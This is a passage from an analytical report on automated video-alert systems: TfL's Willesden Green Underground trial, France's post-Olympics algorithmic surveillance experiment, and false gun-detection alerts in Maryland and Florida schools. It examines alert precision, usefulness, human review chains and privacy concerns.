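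Two triggers caused problems that a more accurate detector would not have fixed. The litter trigger is the clearer example. It was very accurate at finding newspapers and paper cups, but the station already had a regular cleaning schedule, and the alerts frustrated staff so much that TfL turned it off. The other trigger, on one of the platform-end gates, went off every time a train terminated at Willesden Green, because the driver walked through the gate after checking that the train was empty. TfL removed that gate from the system.

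Night-shift supervisors asked TfL to switch off every trigger while the station was closed, except the one for people on the track, because they felt they already knew who was in the building. This was a sensible way to reduce alerts, since it kept the one that could be fatal to miss.

Supervisors also have an advantage over operators in a distant control room because they know the station and can respond at once, for example by sending someone to help a wheelchair user who hasn't realised that the station has no lift. TfL suggests that making the system an essential part of supervisors' equipment would improve the response rate. It might, but supervisors who had to clear 50 alerts a day, most of which needed no action, could easily get into the habit of clearing them without looking.

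### Offering help and accusing someone

A supervisor does little harm by sending a colleague to help someone who turns out not to need it. But if a member of staff wrongly accuses a passenger of dodging a fare, the passenger has reason to be angry, and even a correct accusation can lead to a fight. TfL and the unions therefore agreed not to send fare-evasion alerts to station staff.

The rule given earlier for when to act on an alert leads to different responses to track and fare alerts. The pictures' likelihood ratio, L, has to exceed a threshold that depends on the alert's precision and on how bad a needless response is compared with a miss. Suppose only one track alert in 1,000 is true, but missing a person on the track is 10,000 times as bad as checking needlessly. L then only has to exceed 0.1, so the supervisor should respond unless the pictures strongly suggest a false alert. Now suppose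 nine in ten fare alerts are true, but wrongly confronting a passenger is 20 times as bad as losing a fare. L then has to exceed 2.2, so staff should not confront anyone based on the alert alone.

During school travel hours, the fare detector wrongly reported many parents and children as tailgaters, until TfL configured it to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. TfL had planned for its revenue staff to review every fare alert, but on some days there were more than 300. TfL decided that the detector was accurate enough for the system to acknowledge the alerts automatically.

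After six months, TfL extended the trial to see whether the alerts could help it catch repeat offenders. An employee who saw someone evade a fare would file a report. An inspector would then look for a matching alert and ask the employee to confirm that the images showed the same person. The inspector could then link that person's alerts, work out when they usually travelled and send a team to stop them. Any prosecution would rest on the employee's witness statement, not on the detector's classification of the behaviour as an offence.

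The design was careful and the detector produced over 26,000 fare alerts, but employees filed only a handful of reports and TfL could not build a single case against a repeat offender. More alerts would not have helped, because too few people had time to act as witnesses.

Some alerts can lead to either help or suspicion. The trigger for people on the floor detected passengers who had fallen, but also rough sleepers and beggars at the station entrances. TfL says early alerts allowed staff to offer them care and assistance, but staff could just as easily have used the alerts to move people on.

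### Objections and TfL's replies

O'Malley is enthusiastic about the technology but worries about what else it could do. Nothing technical would stop TfL from using similar cameras to identify people by their faces or to look for political symbols, and Londoners can hardly avoid the Underground.

TfL answered that the trial involved no facial recognition and that the software made no decisions for staff. Its privacy team considered the risk to individuals low because images were blurred and people made the decisions. Yet the same privacy assessment exempts suspected fare evaders from blurring. TfL had first promised to blur all faces, but dropped this for fare evasion in the second half of the trial. It also wanted to keep images of repeat offenders for longer than the usual 14 days. These changes had a limited purpose and went through a formal review, but they show how quickly a system's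 use can expand once it is running.

The assessment also acknowledges that passengers might not expect this kind of analysis and would have no control over it. TfL planned to put up notices in the station. A spokesperson told O'Malley that any use beyond a pilot would depend on full consultation with local communities, experts and others.

### What TfL has done since

TfL had planned to extend the fare detection to more stations (Lawrence, 2023, *AI is being used to catch fare-dodgers on the London Underground*). Its fare-evasion campaign of late 2026 looks quite different. TfL and the British Transport Police send plain-clothes officers to stations based on data and reports from frontline staff (Jaffer, 2026, *Inside TfL's crackdown on North Greenwich station's 'barrier bumpers'*). In its first four weeks, the operation stopped 467 people, of whom 156 received penalty fares and 175 faced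 possible prosecution.

In a separate project supported by TfL, British Transport Police trialled facial recognition at TfL stations (TfL, *British Transport Police trialling live facial recognition at Transport for London stations*, 2026). Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

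TfL's own work on detectors now focuses on people in danger from trains. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) describes a system at Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, that alerts control centre staff to people on the track. TfL installed the system after a serious incident.

The need became clearer after the death of Brian Mitchell, who fell onto the track at Stratford station and was hit by a train. TfL acknowledged in its letter to the coroner, *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), that staff might have noticed how long Mitchell had been sitting on the platform, or realised from a bag left there that someone had fallen. The Willesden Green detector had triggers for both, and for a person on the track. It is uncertain whether the detector would have saved Mitchell. Accident investigators did not find that the first collision was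 likely to have been avoidable, and the trigger for sitting on a bench for a long time went off about five times a day at Willesden Green, so a supervisor might well have ignored it.

In December 2025, TfL began testing track detection at three Central line stations, West Ruislip, East Acton and Mile End, again using existing cameras. This is a shadow trial, in which the detector runs but staff do not respond to its alerts. TfL plans to let staff respond once it trusts the system, but had not done so when it wrote to the coroner in February 2026.

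A second trial, on the Piccadilly line, is meant to combine cameras with ultrasonic sensors. TfL's *Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (2025) set out a £360,000 plan for a shadow trial followed by live use. The contract with Bosch in TfL's *Platform Train Interface Trial* (July 2026) covers only laboratory tests and a shadow trial.

A shadow trial spares staff the false alerts that frustrated supervisors at Willesden Green, and it lets TfL measure precision before anyone depends on the system. But TfL won't learn whether a busy supervisor notices an alert in time until it sends alerts to supervisors. It could test this safely by staging incidents without telling supervisors when they will happen.

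## France's use of algorithmic video surveillance since the 2024 Olympics

France tested similar software at 33 gatherings in 2024, under a law that limits what an alert may be used for. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed the police, rail companies and towns to run such software on live surveillance footage until 31 March 2025. The fullest account of the results is *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation, which was made up of independent experts, members of parliament and organisations that used the software.

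### What the law allowed

Several French towns had bought algorithmic video surveillance software before any law covered it. CNIL, the French data protection authority, objected in 2022 that automatic detection of suspicious behaviour changes the nature of street surveillance as well as its extent, so only a specific law could permit it. Without such a law, for example, a town may not use its street cameras to automatically detect illegally dumped rubbish (CNIL, 2024).

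Article 10 allowed algorithmic video surveillance only at sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and on the transport serving them. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. A decree of 28 August 2023 listed the eight events that the software was allowed to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, people on the ground after a fall, people or vehicles going the wrong way, and intrusions into prohibited or sensitive zones.

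The law allows the software only to draw attention to one of these events ("un signalement d'attention"). Such signals cannot by themselves justify any decision about an individual or any step towards prosecution ("aucune décision individuelle ni aucun acte de poursuite"). People must keep control of the software at all times. The software may not use biometric data and, according to the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, "cannot, in particular, use facial recognition". The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld Article 10, partly because of these limits.

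### Who used the software

The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which probably explains why it wanted help.

The interior ministry chose the software for all participants. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP used a program from the company Wintics, and Cannes used one from Videtics. A third company won the contract for regions with no participants, so its program remained untested. At its largest, the experiment covered about 70 places and 800 cameras. The state spent about €880,000 on the contract, and the other users had to repay part of that.

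Neither program learned from the footage it analysed. Most of the improvement during the year therefore came from better settings, better camera positions and staff getting used to the system.

### How many alerts were correct, and how many were useful

The users counted their own alerts. The table gives the main figures, with percentages worked out from the published totals.

| User and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | Useful |
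|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 79% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Density | 346 | 88% | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 22% | 2 |
| SNCF, six gatherings | Intrusion | 893 | 74% | 6 |
| SNCF, six gatherings | Abandoned objects | 629 | 33% | 1 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | All, mostly density | 431 | 90% | 55 |

Each user defined the useful alerts in the last column differently. RATP counted alerts that operators passed to its security control room. SNCF counted alerts after which staff went to the scene. The Paris police counted any alert that led the command room to take action, but the committee knew of only one police intervention on the ground that resulted from the software. The police figure therefore doesn't show that their alerts were more useful than the others.

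About three quarters of RATP's alerts were correct, but only 14 out of 2,085 were useful. Accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness: density alerts were the most accurate but the least often useful. Abandoned-object alerts were slightly more likely to be useful than intrusion alerts, but only two object alerts were useful, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Comité d'évaluation also repeats SNCF's incorrect claim that more than 80% of its alerts during the Olympics were correct. SNCF had 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six gatherings. Even if all of them had come during the Olympics, its total for the Games would be 767 correct alerts out of 989, or 78%.

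RATP's figure of 62 "operational interventions" over the whole experiment is also too high. Operators passed 62 cases to the control room, but staff intervened in only some of them.

### Buckets and suitcases

SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects are the clearest example of how a correct alert can be useless. During the Olympics, the detector sent 270 of these alerts, of which 168 were false. Of the 102 correct ones, 81 were for cleaning equipment. A bucket that a cleaner has left in a corridor is an unattended object, so the software worked as SNCF intended, but nobody needed to check the bucket for explosives.

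SNCF considered only 21 of the alerts relevant, meaning that the object was dangerous in itself or its contents were hidden, as in a suitcase or an opaque bin bag. Precision was 38% if every unattended object counts as a correct alert, and 8% if only the relevant ones do.

The two kinds of unwanted alert need different remedies. A better detector would stop misclassifying puddles as bags. To stop the alerts about buckets, someone would have to train the detector on which objects belong in a French station, or give it the cleaners' working hours.

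### Why some events were easier to detect

To detect an intrusion, the software only has to find a person and check whether they are inside a zone drawn on the image. Many of the errors arose because the image is flat. The head and chest of a passenger standing on a platform can overlap the track in the image, so the software reports a person on the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, branches, animals and insects caused many false alerts.

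Wrong-way movement is similarly simple to detect, since it depends on position and direction. The Paris police counted no false alerts out of 21, though committee members saw that a single step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert.

The software measures crowd density by counting people, which worked fairly well until they stood so close together that they hid one another. Crowd movements are harder to define, since people leaving a concert also walk in the same direction. The Paris police and SNCF each reported two detections, and RATP had none during the Olympics. These are too few to show whether the software can recognise a dangerous crowd movement.

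Detecting an abandoned object is harder still, because it depends on whether the object's owner has left. The Wintics software could not tell one person from another, so it could treat a bag as attended if a stranger stood next to it after the owner had left. SUBITO's first rule had the same problem, but its solution was to track the owner, which the French rules did not allow. The Wintics detector therefore worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is rare in a busy station.

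The software also had trouble distinguishing objects from their surroundings and from people. Station furniture caused 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts during the Olympics, and reflections, puddles and lighting caused another 35. More seriously, the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people, for objects.

Fall detection failed. In the Paris police's early tests, the software confused a person on the ground with anything of similar size, so the police did not use it for falls during live operations. In Cannes, the other program mistook the pavement for a person. Even a detector that reliably recognised people on the ground would have to distinguish those who had fallen from those who had chosen to lie down.

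Fire detection also worked poorly. Both programs produced false detections from car lights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs, and sunlight on fountains at dawn and dusk. The police recorded seven fire alerts during the Paralympics, three of them false.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection, because Wintics thought its own software wasn't good enough at this. At the film festival in May, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could trigger an alert, while the software missed some of the guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. After the town changed the camera positions and settings, the software recognised soldiers' weapons at the Christmas market, but bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts. One alert sent officers to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a stall.

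Camera position mattered for nearly all these events. The software worked best in corridors and other enclosed spaces, with good light and a camera mounted fairly low. It did much worse at night.

### Fewer false alerts through stricter settings

Some of the good results came from setting the software to detect less. Users often set the density alert to go off only in a very tight crowd, for example more than ten people at over five per square metre. With settings like these, Cannes received no density alerts during the festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert.

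SNCF reported that all its density alerts during the Olympics were correct, but there were only five. A detector whose alerts were correct 55% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all five right.

Hardly anyone measured how many real events the software missed. The committee repeatedly asked users to check a sample of the footage, but only some did, and only occasionally. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no misses on the cameras it had set up. This is weak evidence, since an event that neither the software nor the staff noticed would not appear in an incident report. When overcrowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, none of the cameras set up to detect density had a suitable view.

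At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols in the restricted area. When the committee asked, the police confirmed that there had been no other patrols. This was a quick and useful test, and the committee would have liked users to test the software further by deliberately leaving bags or walking into restricted zones. RATP considered using its own staff to test the detection of crowd movements in a closed station, but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law limiting the surveillance allowed such a test.

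### Too many alerts in Cannes

During the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or one every 30 seconds, day and night, for the single police officer on duty. Officers processed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. By comparison, RATP received about 100 alerts a day from 300 cameras during the Olympics.

The officers had to sit in a separate room and keep a register by hand, and they found the work discouraging. The town concluded that they would have been more useful elsewhere. For its later events, it raised the alert threshold, gave officers several screens so that they could do other work, and introduced an electronic log. The officers were much happier with this setup, although many alerts were still wrong.

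In Cannes, the law added to the problem by allowing only municipal police officers to use the software. This excluded the town's regular camera operators, who are administrative staff, even though they knew the cameras best. The committee accepted that this restriction deserves debate, but pointed out that deciding when to send the police is police work.

### How the Paris police and the rail companies differed

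The rail companies had an easier task than the Paris police. They used fixed cameras already in their stations, and SNCF initially spent almost two weeks adjusting the software before a gathering. The police mostly put up temporary cameras, often high above the street, and had less than three days for each of their early tests. They trained fewer than ten operators for the Olympics and about twenty more for the Paralympics.

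SNCF's alerts appeared in the video system its operators already used, so they could check neighbouring cameras immediately, and SNCF needed no extra staff for this. RATP placed a team in a separate room to check the alerts and pass the serious ones to its control room. The team dealt with nearly all the false alerts, so few reached the control room.

Police operators had to work with three different interfaces and record each alert in a spreadsheet. The tool was meant to spare people from watching screens, but its alerts were silent, so operators had to keep watching an additional screen to see them. They asked for a sound to accompany each alert.

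Staff opinions reflect these differences. Five of SNCF's six video patrol operators wanted the experiments to continue, although all the SNCF staff who used the software had volunteered. RATP's staff were also enthusiastic, but one police operator told the committee that the software was "perhaps the future, not the present".

The rail companies disagreed about what an alert should show. Alerts showed operators only which camera had detected which kind of event, so they had to find the bag or the intruder themselves. RATP would have liked the software to mark the spot. SNCF preferred its operators to examine the picture without a mark influencing them, although some struggled to work out what had caused an alert. One compromise would be to delay the mark, as Kunar did with mammograms.

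### Where the alerts helped

In the best example, at the Gare du Nord, the software detected a person on the Eurostar tracks who had gone under the front of a train. The operator alerted security staff, and police later arrested the person. An accident could have killed someone and stopped trains to London for hours, so one such detection might justify many false alerts.

Alerts were most useful where staff were too few to see everything but could still respond. SNCF did not use the software at stations near the Stade de France, where there were plenty of officers. It also avoided stations where nobody could arrive in time, since an alert that someone is crossing the tracks is of little use if the nearest guard is several minutes away.

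For the same reason, the Olympics were a poor time to run the experiment. So many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were present that they would have noticed most problems anyway. Vaires-sur-Marne was an exception, because part of the site was a large, uninhabited area without permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could reach it quickly, and drones helped operators check alerts.

Detecting abandoned objects could eventually bring the largest benefit. SNCF sets up security perimeters for about 14,000 of them a year. After finding an object, it has 20 minutes to look for the owner, who is more likely to be nearby if the search starts early. But alerts from the software might also prompt searches for owners who would have come back before anyone noticed the object.

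### The government's case for continuing

The government's delegation for the Games argued that the software had proved effective at detecting intrusions, wrong-way movement, crowd density and crowd movements. The delegation wanted a permanent law with simpler procedures that also covered everyday security and more kinds of event. Under its proposal, people would keep control and facial recognition would remain banned.

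The delegation's most specific argument was about the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, where organisers want to control access to large mountain areas without fencing them off. The surveillance at Vaires-sur-Marne offers some support for this, but it led to only one intervention and produced many false alerts from wind and wildlife, which would also be present in the mountains. The evidence for detecting crowd movements is much weaker than the delegation suggested.

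The Paris police also complained that the law was too slow and narrow for everyday problems. During the Games, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables three nights in a row. Before they knew the cause, the police considered using intrusion detection to find it, but decided that this probably fell outside the law and that the paperwork would take too long. Officers identified the marten by looking through the footage themselves.

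### Objections from CNIL and La Quadrature du Net

CNIL does not reject every use of the software. It called the experiment a turning point that would help define the technology's general role, and has warned that experiments can accustom people to intrusive surveillance.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, opposes the technology altogether. Five associations objected to Article 10 in a submission hosted by the group (La Quadrature du Net, 2023). The group later told the committee that the Games were a pretext for introducing software that does little for security, and that facial recognition would come next. It also argued that a person's silhouette could count as biometric data. The committee disagreed for the time being because the software did not identify anyone, but acknowledged that the point was contested.

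The users' wishes partly support La Quadrature du Net's fear of expansion. RATP staff wanted the software to detect fights and follow individuals, and one wanted it to find unlicensed street vendors. SNCF operators suggested automatic searches for people in real time. The police in Cannes were interested in tracking number plates. The committee found no use outside the legal limits, so the law seems to have restrained users who wanted to go further.

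The national human rights commission (CNCDH) also warned, in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), that automation bias could lead operators to follow the software rather than control it. RATP's operators did not follow it blindly, since they passed on fewer than 1% of its alerts, but it is unknown whether they dismissed the right ones. The experiment also didn't test whether operators did less searching of their own once they had the software, a danger that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a civil liberties group, raised with the committee.

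The public seemed less worried. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% favoured software that detects risky situations without identifying anyone, and 76% favoured software that does identify people. But 62% expected AI to make general surveillance commonplace. More police on the streets was the top public safety priority for 38%, compared with 18% for AI video.

### After the first experiment

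The committee left the decision about the software's future to politicians. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, February 2025) reviewed the experiment for the Senate. According to the Senate's summary, the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, and several considerations favoured an extension.

The first experiment ended on 31 March 2025, according to an Assemblée nationale (lower house of parliament) document on another bill. Any use of the software at public gatherings after that date needed a new legal basis. The government proposed one in Article 35 of its bill for the 2030 Winter Games, which would extend the experiment without making it permanent. The lower house debated the article in its 2025–26 session, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

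Later evaluations covered security at the 2024 Games more broadly. Those listed in an Assemblée nationale paper on the 2030 bill include reports by the deputies Stéphane Peu and Éric Martineau and by the national audit office. The paper cautions that what worked in 2024 may not fully carry over to the Winter Games. According to the Assemblée nationale record, a deputy examining the bill said in committee that reviews of the 2024 Games showed there had been too little time to prepare the algorithmic surveillance. None of these sources establishes how many real events the software misses, which is the main gap in the evidence.

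Article 10 never covered shops. CNIL found that Veesion's software, which looks for suspicious gestures in shops, did not comply with data protection law, and in June 2024 a Conseil d'État judge refused to suspend that finding. A later bill would allow such software in shops. The deputy responsible for examining the bill rewrote it to include Article 10's safeguards, according to the Assemblée nationale report on the bill.

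As of December 2026, these proposals don't amount to a general right to analyse footage from France's street cameras. Some local authorities appear to have used such software without permission. The committee mentions the Loire-Atlantique department, which installed it on the Saint-Nazaire bridge in June 2023 and went to court after the prefecture objected.

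## Two false gun alerts in American schools

Most wrong alerts in the French experiment wasted a few seconds of an operator's time, but a wrong alert from a gun detector in a school can bring armed police to a child. This happened twice in late 2025, even though people checked the pictures before police arrived. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, officials recognised a false alert and cancelled it within two minutes, but the principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, the detector supplier's reviewers passed on a picture of a boy with a clarinet as a suspected gun.

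### Who checks an alert in Baltimore County

Kenwood belongs to Baltimore County Public Schools, a district that started using a detector called Gun Detect in 2023. The Virginia company Omnilert built it to search images from existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilert?* that all 165 schools in the district had it by the spring of 2024.

An alert that scores above the threshold goes first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, a service for which the district budgeted $560,000 a year. They can pass it on to the district's safety department. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff there either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody should take further action. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for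 awareness purposes".

The district's description doesn't mention Omnilert's reviewers, so a reader would think the district's own staff were the first people to look at the picture.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school district and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Three of them decided to cancel it. The other twelve presumably received it just to stay informed.

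### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home from football practice. Allen was holding a bag of Doritos. The district published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
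| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The four students later sued. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), republished from the news site Maryland Matters, describes their complaint. They allege that six police cars had surrounded them by 7:21, two minutes before the district says the first officer arrived. They also allege that many officers had drawn their guns, and that police forced all four to the ground, handcuffed them and searched them.

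The principal, Catherine Smith, gave a different impression of how many students police had searched. In a statement after the incident, quoted in a CNN report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Smith referred to one individual whom police had searched and other students who had witnessed it. Police body cameras recorded the encounter, so a court should be able to determine the number.

The message changed as people passed it on. Omnilert flagged an object that might be a gun. Nineteen minutes later, the first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The precinct had heard this from a police officer, who had heard it from a principal. Neither had seen a gun, though both would normally be good sources. The only evidence was a picture that three officials had already rejected.

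It isn't clear how much of this the police knew. The district's timeline mentions only a call to the precinct. The students allege that the resource officer also forwarded a screenshot. If so, someone in the police department had another chance to check the image before the police cars arrived.

The principal may have thought she was asking for a routine check. According to the complaint, she texted colleagues afterwards that the resource officer "had patrol car roll through" and that the supposed gun was a bag of chips. But she may have been playing the incident down in those texts.

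### Why the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated the incident and reported its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of them. Smith opened the alert in a text message, clicked a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text announcing the cancellation.

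Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only later. By then she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who told her they had already cleared the school grounds.

This explanation is most convincing if the cancellation arrived while she was watching the video. But the students allege that she opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. If so, the cancellation would already have been on her phone. She could still have missed it, because the link in the first message leads out of the text messages, and a picture of a boy holding something looks the same after a cancellation.

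The students also allege that she took no steps to check whether the alert was still active, which conflicts with her statement that she tried to reach safety staff. If she believed there might be a gun outside the school and couldn't reach the safety office, she had a good reason to call the resource officer, but if she didn't try, she skipped the step the district's procedure depends on. The district expects administrators to deal with the safety office directly.

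Either way, the procedure gave her no power to validate an alert, but she could still bring the police to the school with a phone call, without overruling the reviewers. Under the rules, some people decided on alerts and others were only made aware of them, but the software sent both groups an alarming picture at the same time.

If she sent a screenshot, it made the problem worse, because a cancellation goes to the people on the system's list and not to anyone who was forwarded a copy outside the system. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a similar warning from the inspector general, that the district loses control over alert notifications once police become involved.

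The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is about 6% with three recipients and about 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵) with fifteen. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but the district has had thousands of alerts, so even a rare mistake will eventually happen.

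### What set off the alert

The inspector general concluded that the detector "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" but reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The hand was near his hip or pocket and held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the way the item reflected light played a part. Omnilert's spokesperson likewise said that the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image, made it look like a gun. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that it did.

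These explanations are consistent with each other, and they suggest that the contents of the bag hardly mattered. If a small, shiny object at the right angle can set off an alert, a phone or a bunch of keys might too. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, Omnilert advertises that its product can tell guns from objects such as phones and hand tools.

### Whether the alert was biased

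Allen and his friends are Black, and people had complained to the inspector general that the detector singled out students of colour and disadvantaged students. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, explaining that the software analyses moving objects and does not use a person's race or gender.

That explanation rules out only the most direct kind of bias. Software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one group than another, for example if its training pictures showed guns mostly in darker hands, or if it has more trouble distinguishing an object from a hand at certain levels of contrast. Neither is necessarily true of Omnilert. To find out, someone would have to compare the detector's false alert rates for students of different races in front of similar cameras. The Baltimore Banner and WMAR accounts mention no such comparison.

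Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the authorities if the boys had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, so a finding about the software can't settle it. The people who receive alerts could respond to them in a biased way even if the detector is unbiased, as with the hypothetical operator who escalates more alerts about teenagers. One case is not enough to show whether that happened here.

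### Training and practice

District officials told investigators that principals and assistant principals had been trained in person before the system went live. The inspector general could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance records. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

Principals may also have had little practice with alerts. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff had received thousands since 2023. If the total was 5,000 over two years, the safety office would have handled about seven a day, while an average school would have received little more than one a month. A principal who sees alerts that rarely is more likely to be frightened by one than the overloaded police in Cannes were, and may forget that alerts are usually cancelled.

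This supports leaving the decision to the safety office, whose reviewers got it right. It also gives reason to doubt that training alone will fix the problem, since people forget procedures they seldom use.

### How many alerts needed the police

According to inspector general figures cited by Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

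These figures mean that of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, Omnilert forwarded about 400, and the police needed to hear about fewer than four. The company's monitoring saved a lot of unnecessary work, but the district's staff still had to dismiss at least 99 alerts for each one that mattered.

The students allege in their complaint that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, a stronger claim than the inspector general made. Matthews points out that some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The French rail companies also had fewer useful alerts than correct ones. But for a principal deciding whether to call the police, the share of useful alerts is the right guide, because it shows how rarely a call is necessary.

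Neither figure measures sensitivity. Nobody knows how many guns passed in front of the district's cameras without an alert.

### The case of Allen v. Omnilert

The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. They are suing Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has yet tested their allegations.

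The software allegedly reported a 90% probability of a gun. This score is only meaningful if Omnilert has calibrated it. That seems doubtful because so few forwarded alerts required the police, but a fair test would require knowing the other alerts' scores and which of those alerts showed real guns.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, also alleges on its web page *Omnilert Litigation* that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert. If so, two sets of people looked at the same alert within about two minutes, and only the second recognised the mistake. The reviewers may have seen the 90% score, which could have made the object look more like a gun to them. They also knew that someone at the district would look again, which makes it easier to pass on a doubtful picture.

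The principal could have made the opposite assumption, that any alert that reached her phone had already been checked. Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect if each counts on the others to catch mistakes.

In their complaint, the students also accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). This is hard to accept literally, because the district had a procedure for cancelling alerts and the people responsible followed it within two minutes. A stronger criticism is that nothing in the procedure stopped someone from sending a cancelled alert to the police.

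An Omnilert spokesperson told Maryland Matters that the company could not comment on litigation, and county police and school officials also declined to comment on the lawsuit. Bot Mutiny reports that the company told The Baltimore Banner it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced". After the 2025 incident, Omnilert expressed regret but said the system had worked as designed, because its purpose is to detect a possible threat and pass it to people for review.

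The court may have to decide how far that defence extends. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Eberhart (2026) in *Omnilert faces civil rights lawsuit over Baltimore County error* that the students' lawyers must prove a direct link between the product and the harm, but that what school officials and police did afterwards doesn't necessarily erase any negligence by the company. If courts disagree with her, a vendor could escape responsibility for almost any false alert by having a person look at it later.

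The students want damages. They also want the court to stop the county and its schools from using this or any comparable detector until they have trained their staff and have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

### The opposite mistake in Nashville

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun its detector missed. In January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The detector was running but sent no alert before the shooting began. Omnilert says the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Antonyous Henin, a student who survived the attack, sued the company and its installer in May 2026. Henin alleges, among other things, that Omnilert did not adequately explain how camera placement, distance and lighting limit the product.

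Human review could not have helped at Antioch, because reviewers see only what the detector flags. If Omnilert responded to the Kenwood case by raising its threshold, it would risk more misses like the one at Antioch. A reviewer can also cause a miss by dismissing an alert about a real gun.

### A clarinet in Florida

ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, also has people check what its software flags. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* explains that images of a potential gun go to the company's headquarters, where a person decides whether the weapon looks real. Seminole County Public Schools in Florida has worked closely with ZeroEyes since 2021.

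On 9 December 2025, the software flagged someone in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School, and the company's reviewers passed the image on. The police received a description of a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school went into a "Code Red" lockdown, and officers arrived within minutes.

The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes the search, drawing on the police report. An officer searched classrooms but found nobody matching the description and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, the officer found a boy with a clarinet. The boy was wearing a military costume with a tactical vest for the school's Christmas dress-up day, and he said he hadn't realised how he was holding the instrument. The police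 took no further action.

The two news reports agree that a second review caught the mistake within minutes, but they differ about how the dispatchers learned of it. According to the Post, somebody looked more closely at the image that ZeroEyes had flagged. WKMG says the correction came from a further review of the school's cameras. If the Post is right, the flagged image was enough to cast doubt on the rifle and the first reviewer needed only more time, whereas WKMG's account implies that the reviewer needed more footage.

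### Why reviewers pass on false alerts

The clarinet was a difficult case. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said that the boy appeared to be aiming at a door and looked very much like a shooter. The costume must have made this more convincing. But reviewers should expect cases like this, because the software discards thousands of clarinets and sends them the ones that look like rifles. Someone who could easily tell a clarinet from a rifle in ordinary photographs may do much worse on pictures that a detector has already misclassified.

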